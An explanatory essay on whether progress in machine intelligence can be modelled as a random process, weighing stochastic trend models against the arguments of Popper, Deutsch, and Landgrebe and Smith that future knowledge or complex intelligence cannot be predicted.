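# Can progress in machine intelligence be modelled as a random process, and does its unpredictability rule out trend forecasting?

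## What it means to model AI progress as a random process

Researchers disagree about whether statistics can usefully model the pace of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Some hold that intelligence, or the process of discovery that produces it, is too irregular to model statistically. Others hold that a forecaster can project a trend, with a stated margin of error, without foreseeing any of the steps that make it up.

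Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, take a strongly sceptical view. They argue that human intelligence arises from a complex system, that mathematics can capture such systems only partially, and that past data may therefore fail to support predictions of their future behaviour. Their argument concerns whether machines can have general human intelligence, so applying it to forecasts of AI progress requires a further inference. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, approach the question by studying technology costs. They concede that forecasting innovation might look like an oxymoron, since people generally think of innovations as new and unanticipated, but they still forecast the costs of 53 technologies.

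### The basic terms

A random process is a quantity that changes over time partly by chance. Statisticians describe one by giving the probabilities of its possible paths, and treat the actual history as one of those paths. The drift is the average change per period, and the noise is the chance part of each period's change. If the quantity measures AI capability, steady growth in computing power and research staff would contribute to the drift, and luck in which ideas worked in a given year would contribute to the noise. Analysts often apply the model to the logarithm of a quantity, so that constant drift means constant percentage growth.

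Stationarity is the condition that the probabilities governing the changes stay the same over time. The quantity itself may rise for decades, as long as the odds of a given yearly gain stay the same. Forecasters need some constancy of this kind, as *Stationary Processes*, a chapter in a time series textbook, explains: to predict, "we must assume that something does not vary with time". A forecaster who extends a straight line assumes that the slope is constant, while one who uses a stochastic model assumes that the odds are.

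A structural break is a lasting change in the drift or the noise. Whether AI faces one is disputed. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that without new breakthroughs, growth could plausibly level off instead of continuing exponentially. The evidence is tentative because the paper tests each model on the same data used to fit it, and the plateau model has more parameters to adjust.

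The drift could also rise. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study the case in which AI systems speed up AI research. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, each one multiplies capability, and the next tends to arrive sooner when capability is higher. The drift therefore rises with capability, but it follows a fixed rule, so outcomes can still be calculated. If the timing of improvements were not random, the equations would give a single date at which capability becomes infinite. With random timing, they give a spread of possible dates. Li and colleagues offer their numbers as illustrations, not as forecasts of AI development.

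That spread is an example of a distributional forecast, which gives probabilities for a range of outcomes instead of one number. Li and colleagues cite a famous forecast that gave only a single date. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues note that it was still finite a month before that date. A planner can't tell from a single date how wrong it may be, whereas Farmer and Lafond wrote in 2015 that solar modules had roughly a 5% chance of costing at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The statistician Rob Hyndman, in an interview for Monash University's *Forecasts are always wrong (but we need them anyway)*, describes the forecaster's task as understanding how wrong a forecast can be, and with what probability.

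### Two kinds of trend

Two models can have the same drift and still disagree about the future. In a fixed trend with noise, each observation scatters around a set line:

yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

Here yₜ is the measure at time t, y₀ its starting value, μ the drift and eₜ the noise at that moment. In a random walk with drift, each period starts from wherever the last one ended:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

If we write the walk out from the beginning, we get yₜ = y₀ + μt + (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₜ). Its value at time t includes every shock since the start, while the fixed trend's value includes only the current one.

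Suppose a new AI system scores well above the trend. A forecaster who believes in a fixed trend attributes this to luck and expects the next system to fall back to the line, while one who believes in a random walk draws a line with the same slope from the new, higher point. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, describes random-walk forecasts as a trend line that is always "re-anchored" on the last observed value.

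The difference between a fixed trend and a random walk matters most for forecast error. SMU's *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals*, a teaching note, compares 100 simulated observations of each, with the same slope and the same size of noise. The fixed-trend series crosses its trend line often, while the random walk stays to one side for long stretches. Forecast error around a fixed trend is as large one year ahead as twenty years ahead, but for a random walk it grows with the square root of the number of years ahead. According to the note, most economists find the constant margin of error too optimistic for the data they work with.

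AI progress probably involves both lasting and temporary shocks. Researchers do not forget a training method that works, so a lucky discovery should raise performance permanently. But a score on a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems, also reflects chance features of the test, such as a question style that happens to suit one system, and these effects should disappear at the next measurement. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts of technology costs on average, especially over short periods. It is also more cautious because it allows for larger errors.

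### A nine-year example

Suppose a quantity follows a random walk and gains 1 unit a year on average. Each year's noise is independent and has a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.5 units, so the uncertainty in any one year's gain is half the average gain.

Over nine years the expected gain is 9. The yearly variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up to nine times 0.25, or 2.25. Because good and bad years partly cancel, the standard deviation of the nine-year gain is the square root of 2.25, which is 1.5, or about 17% of the expected gain.

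| Years ahead | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 9 | 9 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 25 | 25 | 2.5 | 10% |

As the forecast period lengthens, the error grows in units but shrinks relative to the gain, so the long run can correctly be called either harder or easier to predict. If the shocks follow a bell curve, about 95% of nine-year gains fall between 6 and 12 units. Since the quantity rises about 1 unit a year, an error of 1.5 units means an error of roughly a year and a half in the date at which it reaches a given level.

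All of this assumes that the forecaster knows the drift exactly, that the drift never changes, and that the yearly shocks are independent. If the true drift were 0.8 or 1.2 instead of 1, the expected nine-year gain would be 7.2 or 10.8. The forecast would be off by 1.8, which is more than the standard deviation in the example, and this error grows in proportion to time, faster than the standard deviation, which grows with the square root of time. If the shocks were not independent, and in the extreme case the same shock recurred every year, the shocks would never offset one another and the nine-year gain would have a standard deviation of 4.5, half the expected gain. AI presumably lies between independence and this extreme, since an investment boom or a chip shortage can last for several years.

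The drift in the example is also generously large, at twice the noise. Nau's figures for the S&P 500 share index from 1950 to 2009 show an average gain of 0.57% a month with a standard deviation of 4.2%. At that ratio, the expected gain takes about four and a half years to equal one standard deviation. Nau warns that drift is hard to estimate from any finite stretch of history when it is very small relative to the noise. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, adds that forecasters' stated ranges tend to be too narrow in practice, because forecasts often do worse on new data than their fit to old data suggests. The 17% is therefore better read as a minimum.

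### Three things that people call unpredictable

Part of the dispute comes from people using "unpredictable" in different senses. When they call AI unpredictable, they may mean that nobody can say what an intelligent agent will do next, what researchers will discover, or how high a measure of capability will be on a given date. Evidence for one of these claims may have little bearing on the others.

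*Expected Creative Surprises*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that a weak chess player can predict that the former world champion Garry Kasparov will beat him, but cannot predict Kasparov's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Kasparov does. Yudkowsky then imagines a machine that picks its moves at random, using the same probabilities that he would assign to Kasparov's moves. He is equally uncertain about each move against either opponent, but he expects to beat the machine and lose to Kasparov. In *Belief in Intelligence* he gives the example of a passenger in an unfamiliar city who cannot predict any of the turns a friend will take on the way to the airport but is confident that they will get there.

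These examples show that unpredictable steps can lead to a predictable result, but they do not show that AI progress is such a case. The passenger knows the friend's goal and has good reason to think the friend can reach it, and Kasparov has a long record of winning. AI companies are plainly trying to build more capable systems, but whether they will succeed, and how fast, is the question at issue. Any confidence about either has to come from the record of AI progress.

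Nobody can describe next year's key idea in detail without more or less having it already, but it may still be possible to estimate how often ideas come and how much they tend to help. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* describes an attempt to do this for speedrunning, the pastime of finishing video games as fast as possible. Epoch AI used records from 25 categories to model the size of successive improvements. The model clearly outperformed a forecast of no improvement, even though it contained no information about which trick a player would find next. Epoch AI then adapted it to machine-learning benchmarks, which have much shorter histories.

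Forecasting the level of a measure requires even less, but the choice of measure matters a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. For instance, AI models abruptly got better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. A forecaster could have predicted the general trend correctly and still missed that jump. A correct forecast of the level also doesn't establish what that level means in practice. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, accepts that extending a steady line by a year or two often works reasonably well, but objects that the important unknown is which level corresponds to which real-world event.

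### What would defeat a stochastic model

A stochastic model needs probabilities that stay stable long enough for someone to estimate them. If the odds of a large advance next year have no stable relation to past odds, a fitted trend describes only the past. Landgrebe and Smith think that complex systems don't meet this condition. Statistical learning assumes that past and future data come from one fixed distribution, but they argue that human intelligence and its environment keep producing situations from outside it.

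Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) raise a milder form of the worry in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They point out that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. They also note that forecasts can change the odds. The semiconductor industry planned around Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which helped to keep it true. Still, a single structural break does not mean there are no stable probabilities. It spoils earlier forecasts, but forecasters can fit the trend again afterwards, and if breaks have come at a fairly regular rate, they can allow for more of them.

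Averaging can also fail when some shocks are very large. The nine-year calculation works because no single year is likely to outweigh the other eight. Nau's share index departs from this a little. Its 714 months include falls of 24.5% in October 1987 and 18.6% in October 2008, although a bell curve would produce a shock of five standard deviations only about once in 1.7 million months. Averaging still works for the index, with a warning about crashes. But under the Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails, the average of nine shocks is exactly as spread out as one shock, so a longer horizon does not make the forecast relatively more precise.

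Li and colleagues find a related difficulty in their own model. If a forecaster does not know how strongly AI speeds up AI research, and cannot exclude values just above the threshold for runaway growth, the average waiting time for runaway growth is infinite, even if it is certain to happen. Such extreme uncertainty rules out averages and standard deviations, but it still allows some statements of probability, such as a median date.

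Modelling AI progress as a random process requires a consistent quantity to model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems and warns that a record can hold many scores "yet fail to measure one stable quantity". He compared an older and a newer version of the time horizon, a measure of how long a task an AI system can complete. Across the same seven systems, differences between systems were about 20% larger on the newer version, on a logarithmic scale. The estimate is rough because so few systems had scores on both versions. Costa concludes that a forecast with a specific date is as much a claim about a particular measuring system as about AI, but he does not conclude that forecasting is impossible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to address the problem by combining many benchmarks into one ability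 score.

Randomness alone does not prevent forecasting. A forecaster who faces pure chance can still be calibrated, which means that events given a probability of 10% happen about one time in ten. Yudkowsky remarks that calibration alone is easy to achieve, since a person who gives each of 37 legal chess moves a probability of 1 in 37 is perfectly calibrated but has said almost nothing. Randomness does make forecasts less precise. Nau looked at 2,669 daily values of the euro in dollars from 1999 to 2009 and found an almost perfect random walk without drift, in which past changes gave no useful hint of whether the next would be up or down. He could still give a 95% range for the rate four weeks ahead, from 1.350 to 1.486. When he used only the more turbulent period from January 2008 onward, the range widened to between 1.306 and 1.530. He had to assume how much of the past was relevant, because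 this could not be determined from the data.

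## The case that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Nau's currency forecasts depended on a judgement about how much of the past was relevant. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) thought that where knowledge is growing, no stretch of the past is enough to forecast from. He argued from logic rather than from forecasters' track records that anyone who can describe a discovery in advance has already made it. AI progress consists largely of discoveries, now made by machines as well as people. If Popper's argument applies to the pace of discovery as well as to single discoveries, a trend fitted to AI ability is of little use for forecasting, however well it fits past data.

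### Popper's argument

Popper attacked historicism in *The Poverty of Historicism*, which appeared as articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957. He used the term for the belief that social science should aim to predict history and can do so by finding the laws or trends that underlie it. Marxism was his leading example. The logical argument is in the book's preface, which Masrani quotes at length in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* to criticise very long-range forecasting.

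Popper first claims that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) gives the example of antibiotics, whose effects nobody could have foreseen before their discovery. Popper then argues that nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow. He concludes that nobody can predict the course of history, so there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and historicism fails.

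The argument depends on the claim that future knowledge cannot be predicted. Popper thought this claim convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", but he also offered a proof, and he credited its technique to a communication from the mathematician Alan Turing in about 1950. Suppose a scientist or a computing machine tries to work out today what it will discover next month. To do so, it has to reproduce the reasoning that leads to the discovery. If it finishes early, it has made the discovery early, and if it takes the full month, the answer comes too late to be a prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarises the point as the claim that no predictor, human or otherwise, can foresee its own future results. Popper extended this from single predictors to whole societies.

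He immediately limited the conclusion, saying that the argument rules out historical predictions only so far as new knowledge affects the outcome. Economists may still test a theory by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. McDonough gives the example of a forecast that a specified tax cut will bring growth of 2–3% over the next year, which the argument allows, unlike Marx's forecast that capitalism must give way to socialism. This exception helps AI forecasters less than it helps economists, because a tax cut can work in ways that are already understood, whereas a gain in AI ability is often itself a piece of new knowledge.

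### Laws, trends and conditions

Popper supported the argument by distinguishing conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thought that most predictions in natural science are conditional. Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally because they know both the laws and the conditions, and because the solar system is isolated, stationary and recurrent. Popper said that modern society is surely not such a system.

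Popper used "stationary" to mean that a system keeps repeating itself. In statistics, a series that climbs for decades is not stationary, but its yearly changes may be, as in a random walk with drift. A society could therefore fail Popper's test and still produce data that a statistician can model.

Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A law is universal, while a trend is a fact about one stretch of history and lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. He wrote that the historicist "cannot imagine a change in the conditions of change". Popper did not deny that trends exist or that observing them is useful, but he argued that a trend itself needs explaining and so cannot be the basis for a prophecy.

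Masrani applies this to computing. Max Daniel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, had argued that predicting AI differs from predicting climate only in degree. He said that forecasters in both fields use laws and trends, and that one can calculate the cost of computing power if Moore's law continues. Masrani replies that Moore's law is merely a trend, while climate science relies on physical laws such as the greenhouse effect. He compares careless extrapolation to measuring a child at one foot tall at age one and two feet at age two, then predicting a height of fifty feet at age fifty.

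Climate and AI forecasts do differ, but less sharply than Masrani suggests. The temperature in 2100 also depends on emissions, which depend on inventions and policies that no physical law determines. Climate scientists therefore publish separate projections for different emission paths. AI forecasters could do the same for different levels of investment, but they have no counterpart to greenhouse physics, only measured relationships between computing power and performance. Climate forecasts thus rely more on physical laws than AI forecasts do, which seems close to the difference in degree that Daniel describes.

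### Deutsch's stronger version

Popper's preface leaves room for probabilistic forecasts, but the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computation and a follower of Popper, rejects those as well. Zender, in *The Unknowable Future*, quotes his view that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" where new knowledge will play a significant part. If Deutsch is right, a forecast of AI progress that assigns probabilities to a range of dates is no better founded than one that gives a single date.

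Deutsch explained his reasons in a podcast interview with Walker, *Against Bayesianism*. He imagined someone in 1900 forecasting the future of energy production. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could produce energy, so the forecaster could not have included nuclear power without making that discovery first. Deutsch then supposed that the forecaster somehow knew about nuclear power. The forecaster might have predicted that the world would burn much less fossil fuel after about 1950 and that carbon dioxide would not build up. This would also have been wrong, because nobody in 1900 knew that an environmental movement would stigmatise nuclear energy. Deutsch counts moral and political ideas as knowledge, even when they are mistaken, and any of them can make a forecast wrong even if it accounted for the physics.

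Deutsch does accept probabilities that come from a good explanation. Physicists can calculate the chance that an object from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, because they understand how such objects move. When Walker asked about the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, Deutsch said that one should "absolutely not" use such numbers to set priorities. He thinks people can plan without them. In *The Principle of Optimism*, a chapter of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he recalls that President Kennedy committed the United States to a moon landing that needed metal alloys nobody had yet invented. He argues that rational people could expect the mission to succeed, but that until far into the project this expectation was not a judgement of probability.

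Deutsch describes rates of progress but draws no dated forecasts from them. He remarked to Walker that computers kept improving rapidly while progress slowed in many other fields, and in the chapter on optimism he writes that knowledge relevant to ageing is "increasing exponentially". By his standard, a legitimate prediction follows from a good explanation, so a run of past doublings would not justify extrapolating Moore's law without an account of why the next doubling should happen.

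Deutsch does not object to dated forecasts as such. He praised a book predicting that the Soviet Union would not survive until 1984, because the book explained why the system could not last. He called the prediction only five years out, though the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, about seven years after that date. The book forecast the course of history in a society full of people having new ideas, and he judged it a success despite an error of several years. A forecaster who had stated that margin of error in advance would have been making a distributional forecast.

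A commenter in *david deutsch on how to think about the future*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes the obvious Bayesian reply that a forecaster can give some probability to an outcome described only in general terms, such as a technological solution that removes a given problem. On this view, the forecaster of 1900 could have given a 20% probability to a then-unknown energy source becoming important within sixty years. Deutsch would answer that the 20% has no basis, whereas the odds in Russian roulette follow from the number of chambers in the gun.

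That disagreement can be partly tested. If several hundred such estimates, some high and some low, proved well calibrated, they would be informative even though no theory produced them. Deutsch could still say that the forecasters could not explain their success or be sure it would last, but he could hardly say that probabilities are impossible to assign.

### The argument against *AI 2027*

Deutsch's followers have used the argument against *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes, in dated steps, how AI systems take over AI research and reach superhuman ability by about the end of 2027. Brett Hall, whose podcast is largely about Deutsch's ideas, made a series of videos criticising it. These critics object that every important step in the scenario depends on ideas nobody has had yet, so the forecast is prophecy however much statistical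 support it has. They also reject the defence that the scenario may be wrong only about timing, because it assumes that the discoveries will come eventually, which they think nobody can know either.

The objection applies more strongly to the scenario's story than to the estimates behind it. Kokotajlo and colleagues supplied the breakthroughs the story needed from ideas that researchers had already proposed, such as letting models reason in internal numerical states instead of in words. Popper would have expected this, since a writer can only describe ideas that already exist. But they also published probabilities for when AI systems would reach certain levels of ability, and these don't specify the methods that would get them there. To dismiss the probabilities, critics need Deutsch's claim about odds as well as Popper's argument about the content of future ideas.

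Masrani, also a Popperian, disputes Hall's statement that all predictions involving people are prophecies. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, he argues that such predictions cannot all be wrong, because anyone could then reverse one and be right. This proves little, since he admits that nobody knows which predictions are good until someone checks. His reading of Popper is more useful. He says Popper's proof applies to the future course of human history, not to predictions about specific events under specific conditions at specific times. As an example of an acceptable prediction, he cites the Argentine economist Javier Milei's forecast that inflation would be about 150% or 450% after currency controls were lifted, depending on how far the demand for money fell. Milei has also predicted a technological singularity without giving a date, and Masrani counts that as prophecy.

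In his earlier essay, Masrani calls the statement that "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" nonsensical. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The statement has a date but no conditions or agreed test. Someone could instead forecast that AI systems will reach a given score on an agreed test within two years if spending on computing keeps growing. That forecast has a date, a condition and a test, so he could hardly object to its form.

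### Does ignorance of content mean ignorance of pace?

David Gordon, in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, argues that Popper's conclusion follows from his definition of "future knowledge" as what people will know later and do not know now. By that definition, nobody has any future knowledge now. But people can still correctly predict what will come to be accepted as knowledge, because the definition doesn't count a successful prediction as future knowledge. Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will not know some of the exam answers, since they cannot know the answers they do not know. The remark is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions.

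Gordon is right about the logic, but Popper could keep most of his case against historicism by presenting the existence of surprises as a well-supported conjecture instead of something strictly proved. Gordon himself says he would bet on unforeseen knowledge shaping history, and hardly anyone in AI research would bet against it.

Gordon mentions but sets aside a reply that matters more for AI forecasting, which is that people can foresee the general outline of a discovery without the details. Some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build one. A forecast of the rate of discovery is even more general. Suppose that discoveries of a certain size have arrived independently at an average of four a year. If the odds stay the same, a forecaster should expect about 36 over the next nine years, with a standard deviation of 6. The forecaster has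 not made any of these discoveries early, because the calculation contains no information about what they will be. Popper's contradiction arises only when a prediction includes the content of the discovery. Epoch AI's model of speedrunning records worked in much the same way as this calculation.

On the morning of 19 September 1994, the mathematician Andrew Wiles was close to giving up on the gap in his proof of Fermat's last theorem when he saw how to close it. Nobody was better placed to judge the odds, and he misjudged them badly. This is good evidence that single breakthroughs are hard to time, but it reveals little about how many important theorems mathematicians will prove in a decade.

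A stronger argument for Popper's followers is that some discoveries change the rate of discovery. Printing did, and AI systems that do AI research may too. If the pace of progress depends on what people know, and nobody can foresee what they will know, then nobody can foresee the pace either. Li and colleagues allow for an accelerating pace in their model, but they assume a fixed rule for the acceleration, and a new discovery could change that rule. How much this matters for AI depends on how often such discoveries come and how large their effects are, and logic alone can't settle either question. A five-year forecast will usually avoid the problem if one arrives every fifty years, but it will usually fail if one arrives every two years, unless the past rate already reflects discoveries of that kind.

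Popperians often cite failed predictions of famine. McDonough uses Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outrun resources because he could not know what people would later learn about growing food. Masrani adds *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*, two widely read warnings from 1968 and 1972. Malthus did extrapolate a trend in population, but his mistake was to allow too little for the growth of farming knowledge. He would have come closer to the truth by assuming that farmers would keep improving their yields, even though he could not predict the discoveries that would make this possible.

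The best Popperian reply is that the rate of discovery is itself a trend and needs an explanation. A rate of four discoveries a year comes from a particular period, with its own funding, institutions and stock of unsolved problems. The forecaster has to explain why those conditions produced that rate and why they should continue. This is a fair demand, and a curve fitted to AI scores doesn't meet it by itself. But it is a demand for a better forecast, and a forecaster can partly meet it by tying progress to growth in computing power and research effort and making the forecast conditional on that growth. The growth also depends partly on new knowledge, such as how to make cheaper chips, so some of Popper's problem remains however far back the explanation goes.

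Popper's argument also relies on extrapolating a trend. It assumes that knowledge will continue to shape history, which the Stanford Encyclopedia presents as extremely likely given the historical evidence. This extrapolation is much more modest than Marx's, and McDonough, who thinks Popper's argument succeeds against Marx's claim to have found scientific laws of history, does not object to it. But it shows that the dispute is over which patterns to trust and for how long.

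It is also unclear how many people hold the view Popper attacks. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse complained in *Historical Laws*, his 1959 review of the book, that Popper had constructed historicism selectively. The same complaint applies to anyone who treats all AI forecasters as believers in an inevitable future. Some do write as if a trend had to continue, but others give a range, state what would change it, and revise it when new systems appear. Popper's charge of a failure of imagination does not fit this second group.

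### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A result from October 2026 provides an unusually clear test of the argument. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether all the constraints in a list can hold at once, when each involves up to three yes-or-no variables. Around the turn of the century, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi put forward the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. With n variables, the number of steps would have to grow at least as fast as 2 to the power cn, for some fixed c above zero. Computer scientists used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard.

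On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation produced by one of its AI systems (*The New York Times*, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and said that an internal model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

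Popper's reasoning applies exactly to the content of this discovery. The central part of the refutation is an algorithm, and anyone who could have written it down in September would have refuted the hypothesis then. But predicting that AI would settle major open problems required no knowledge of an algorithm, or even of which problem would be settled first.

People have tried to predict when computers would prove important theorems, with little success. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years, which was far too early. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The combined answers implied an even chance that AI would be able to solve long-standing mathematical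 problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within about 27 years. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had been open for about a quarter of a century, was settled within three years of the survey, though the comparison is inexact because it is not a Millennium Prize problem.

Deutsch's followers can fairly cite those dates as evidence that the numbers were poor, but the dates are weaker evidence that good numbers are impossible. Two companies reached the result within weeks of each other. If they worked independently, this suggests that the result depended more on the general level of AI systems than on one lucky idea. A forecaster who tracked that level might have had some warning, though a single coincidence can't show how much.

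The refutation also bears on what Deutsch and his followers expect of AI. Some of them hold that language models only recombine their training data, which is hard to reconcile with a new algorithm for a problem that specialists had studied for decades. Deutsch's own claim is more careful. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he wrote that anyone who wants to create AGI will have to drop the technique of setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it. AI companies have kept the technique, and models built with it now produce original mathematics. Deutsch can reply that he was writing about minds that choose their own aims, whereas people posed this problem and a proof has a fixed test of success.

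## The case that intelligence is too irregular to model

Popper and Deutsch argue from the nature of knowledge, but other sceptics start from intelligence itself. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith hold that the mind is too complex to model mathematically. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy hold that people cannot predict the actions of an agent more intelligent than they are. If either view is right, fitting a curve to the growth of machine intelligence may seem pointless.

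### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that nobody will ever build a machine with the general intelligence of a human being, or even of a crow. They reason that engineers could do so only by emulating the human neurocognitive system (roughly, the brain and nervous system) in software, which would take a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves. They hold that nobody can construct such a model for a complex system, and that the neurocognitive system is complex. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and say that getting round the obstacle would take a bigger discovery than calculus.

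Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean more than a system with many parts. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features that they attribute to such systems. The elements come and go, differ in kind and can change their roles, whereas in a model of the planets mass and velocity are enough to work out every interaction. All four fundamental forces of physics may act at once. A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down, its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting, and small initial differences can grow into large ones. A modeller normally begins by fixing the set of states a system can be in, which physicists call its phase space. In chess, these are the possible positions. A conversation has no such fixed set, because the speakers can introduce new subjects and purposes as they go.

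The seventh feature, non-ergodicity, matters most for statistics. A process is ergodic if the average over a long stretch of one history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler tosses a fair coin each round and multiplies her wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. Averaged over all possible gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round, because the midpoint of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a gambler who gets equal numbers of heads and tails multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average wealth is about 131 times the original stake, while the median gambler has about half of 1% of her stake left.

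Landgrebe and Smith think that stochastic models of intelligence fail because the world is non-ergodic. Machine learning relies on the future resembling the training data, but they argue that in a non-ergodic world the next situation depends on one particular history, so no sample of the past can represent the future. They state this very broadly in their book, writing that measuring a complex system's behaviour gives "data to which no predictive model can be made to fit" (quoted in Rapaport 2023, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*).

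The gambling example does not support so strong a claim. The logarithm of the gambler's wealth is a random walk with downward drift. The odds never change, so anyone who knows them can calculate that about 14% of gamblers will be ahead after 100 rounds. The level of every random walk is non-ergodic, because each history's shocks affect it permanently, yet Farmer and Lafond used random walks to forecast technology costs. Forecasters need the changes to be ergodic, not the level. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the gamble is more regular than the systems they have in mind. They therefore need evidence that the changes in real systems are irregular too, which a definition of ergodicity can't provide.

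A common objection to Landgrebe and Smith's view comes from physics. According to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which David Deutsch proposed in 1985, a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, and the brain appears to be one. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the mind is physical, but they reply that nobody can obtain the equations and starting state needed to simulate roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a particular brain particle by particle, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a machine could reach similar abilities in some other way.

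### Rapaport's and Simon's replies

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, objects to the word "impossible". Landgrebe and Smith use it in the strict mathematical sense and cite the halting problem, the proven result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Rapaport points out that they offer no comparable proof. They find each existing method inadequate and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that no adequate method will ever be found. At most, this shows that nobody now knows how to model a complex system.

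Rapaport also asks why an AGI would need a perfect model. People drive cars and hold conversations with a partial picture of the world, and they sometimes crash or miss a pun. A machine would only have to perform within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith reply that their argument does not depend on perfection. They say nobody understands how even a foraging parrot deals with a new situation, so nobody knows how to emulate intelligence, even approximately.

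That reply deals with the charge of perfectionism, but it still assumes that engineers need a model of the mind. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we still don't understand feathers, but we can fly. The developers of large language models trained networks to predict text, without starting from a theory of the brain, and found out afterwards much of what the networks could do. The premise that emulation is the only route to AGI is probably the weakest in the argument, although the book considers other routes and rejects them.

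Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, questions the idea that people cope with complex systems in a way that machines can't. He argues that if people do cope with hurricanes, they do it largely with imperfect computer forecasts, so imperfect models are enough. If relying on such forecasts doesn't count as coping, then people don't cope either, and a machine would not have to in order to match them. Simon also distinguishes copying one particular system from producing another of the same kind. No model can predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but modellers can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, an AGI would not have to copy any particular person.

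Simon raises the point about coping in a separate paper, which Landgrebe and Smith have answered. They accept that the argument he reconstructs is flawed, but deny that it is theirs, because it treats the brain as a kind of computer. Simon also suggests that computer programs can themselves be complex systems, and mentions Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules for switching grid cells on and off produce very intricate patterns. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such programs only mimic some of the output of a complex system. That distinction may matter a great deal to someone who wants to build a mind, but it matters much less to a forecaster, who measures only output.

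### Their claims about language

Language is the best test of the theory, because the book calls mastery of it both necessary and sufficient for AGI. According to the passages Rapaport quotes, nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Every conversation creates its own context, and after a few exchanges the number of possible conversations is astronomically large. The book's examples of likely failures include answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question and failing to understand a pun.

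These claims have not held up well as predictions about behaviour. The AI systems of 2026 explain puns, keep track of long conversations on almost any subject, and usually respond to a plea for help by urging the person to contact emergency services. They still make mistakes, some serious, but they do not show the general breakdown that the theory implies. The number of possible conversations matters less than Landgrebe and Smith suppose, since a network can continue a conversation that is new to it, much as a child can understand a new sentence. In 2023 Rapaport already thought that ChatGPT arguably met the book's standard of appropriate response, though he agreed with Landgrebe and Smith that it did not understand what it was saying.

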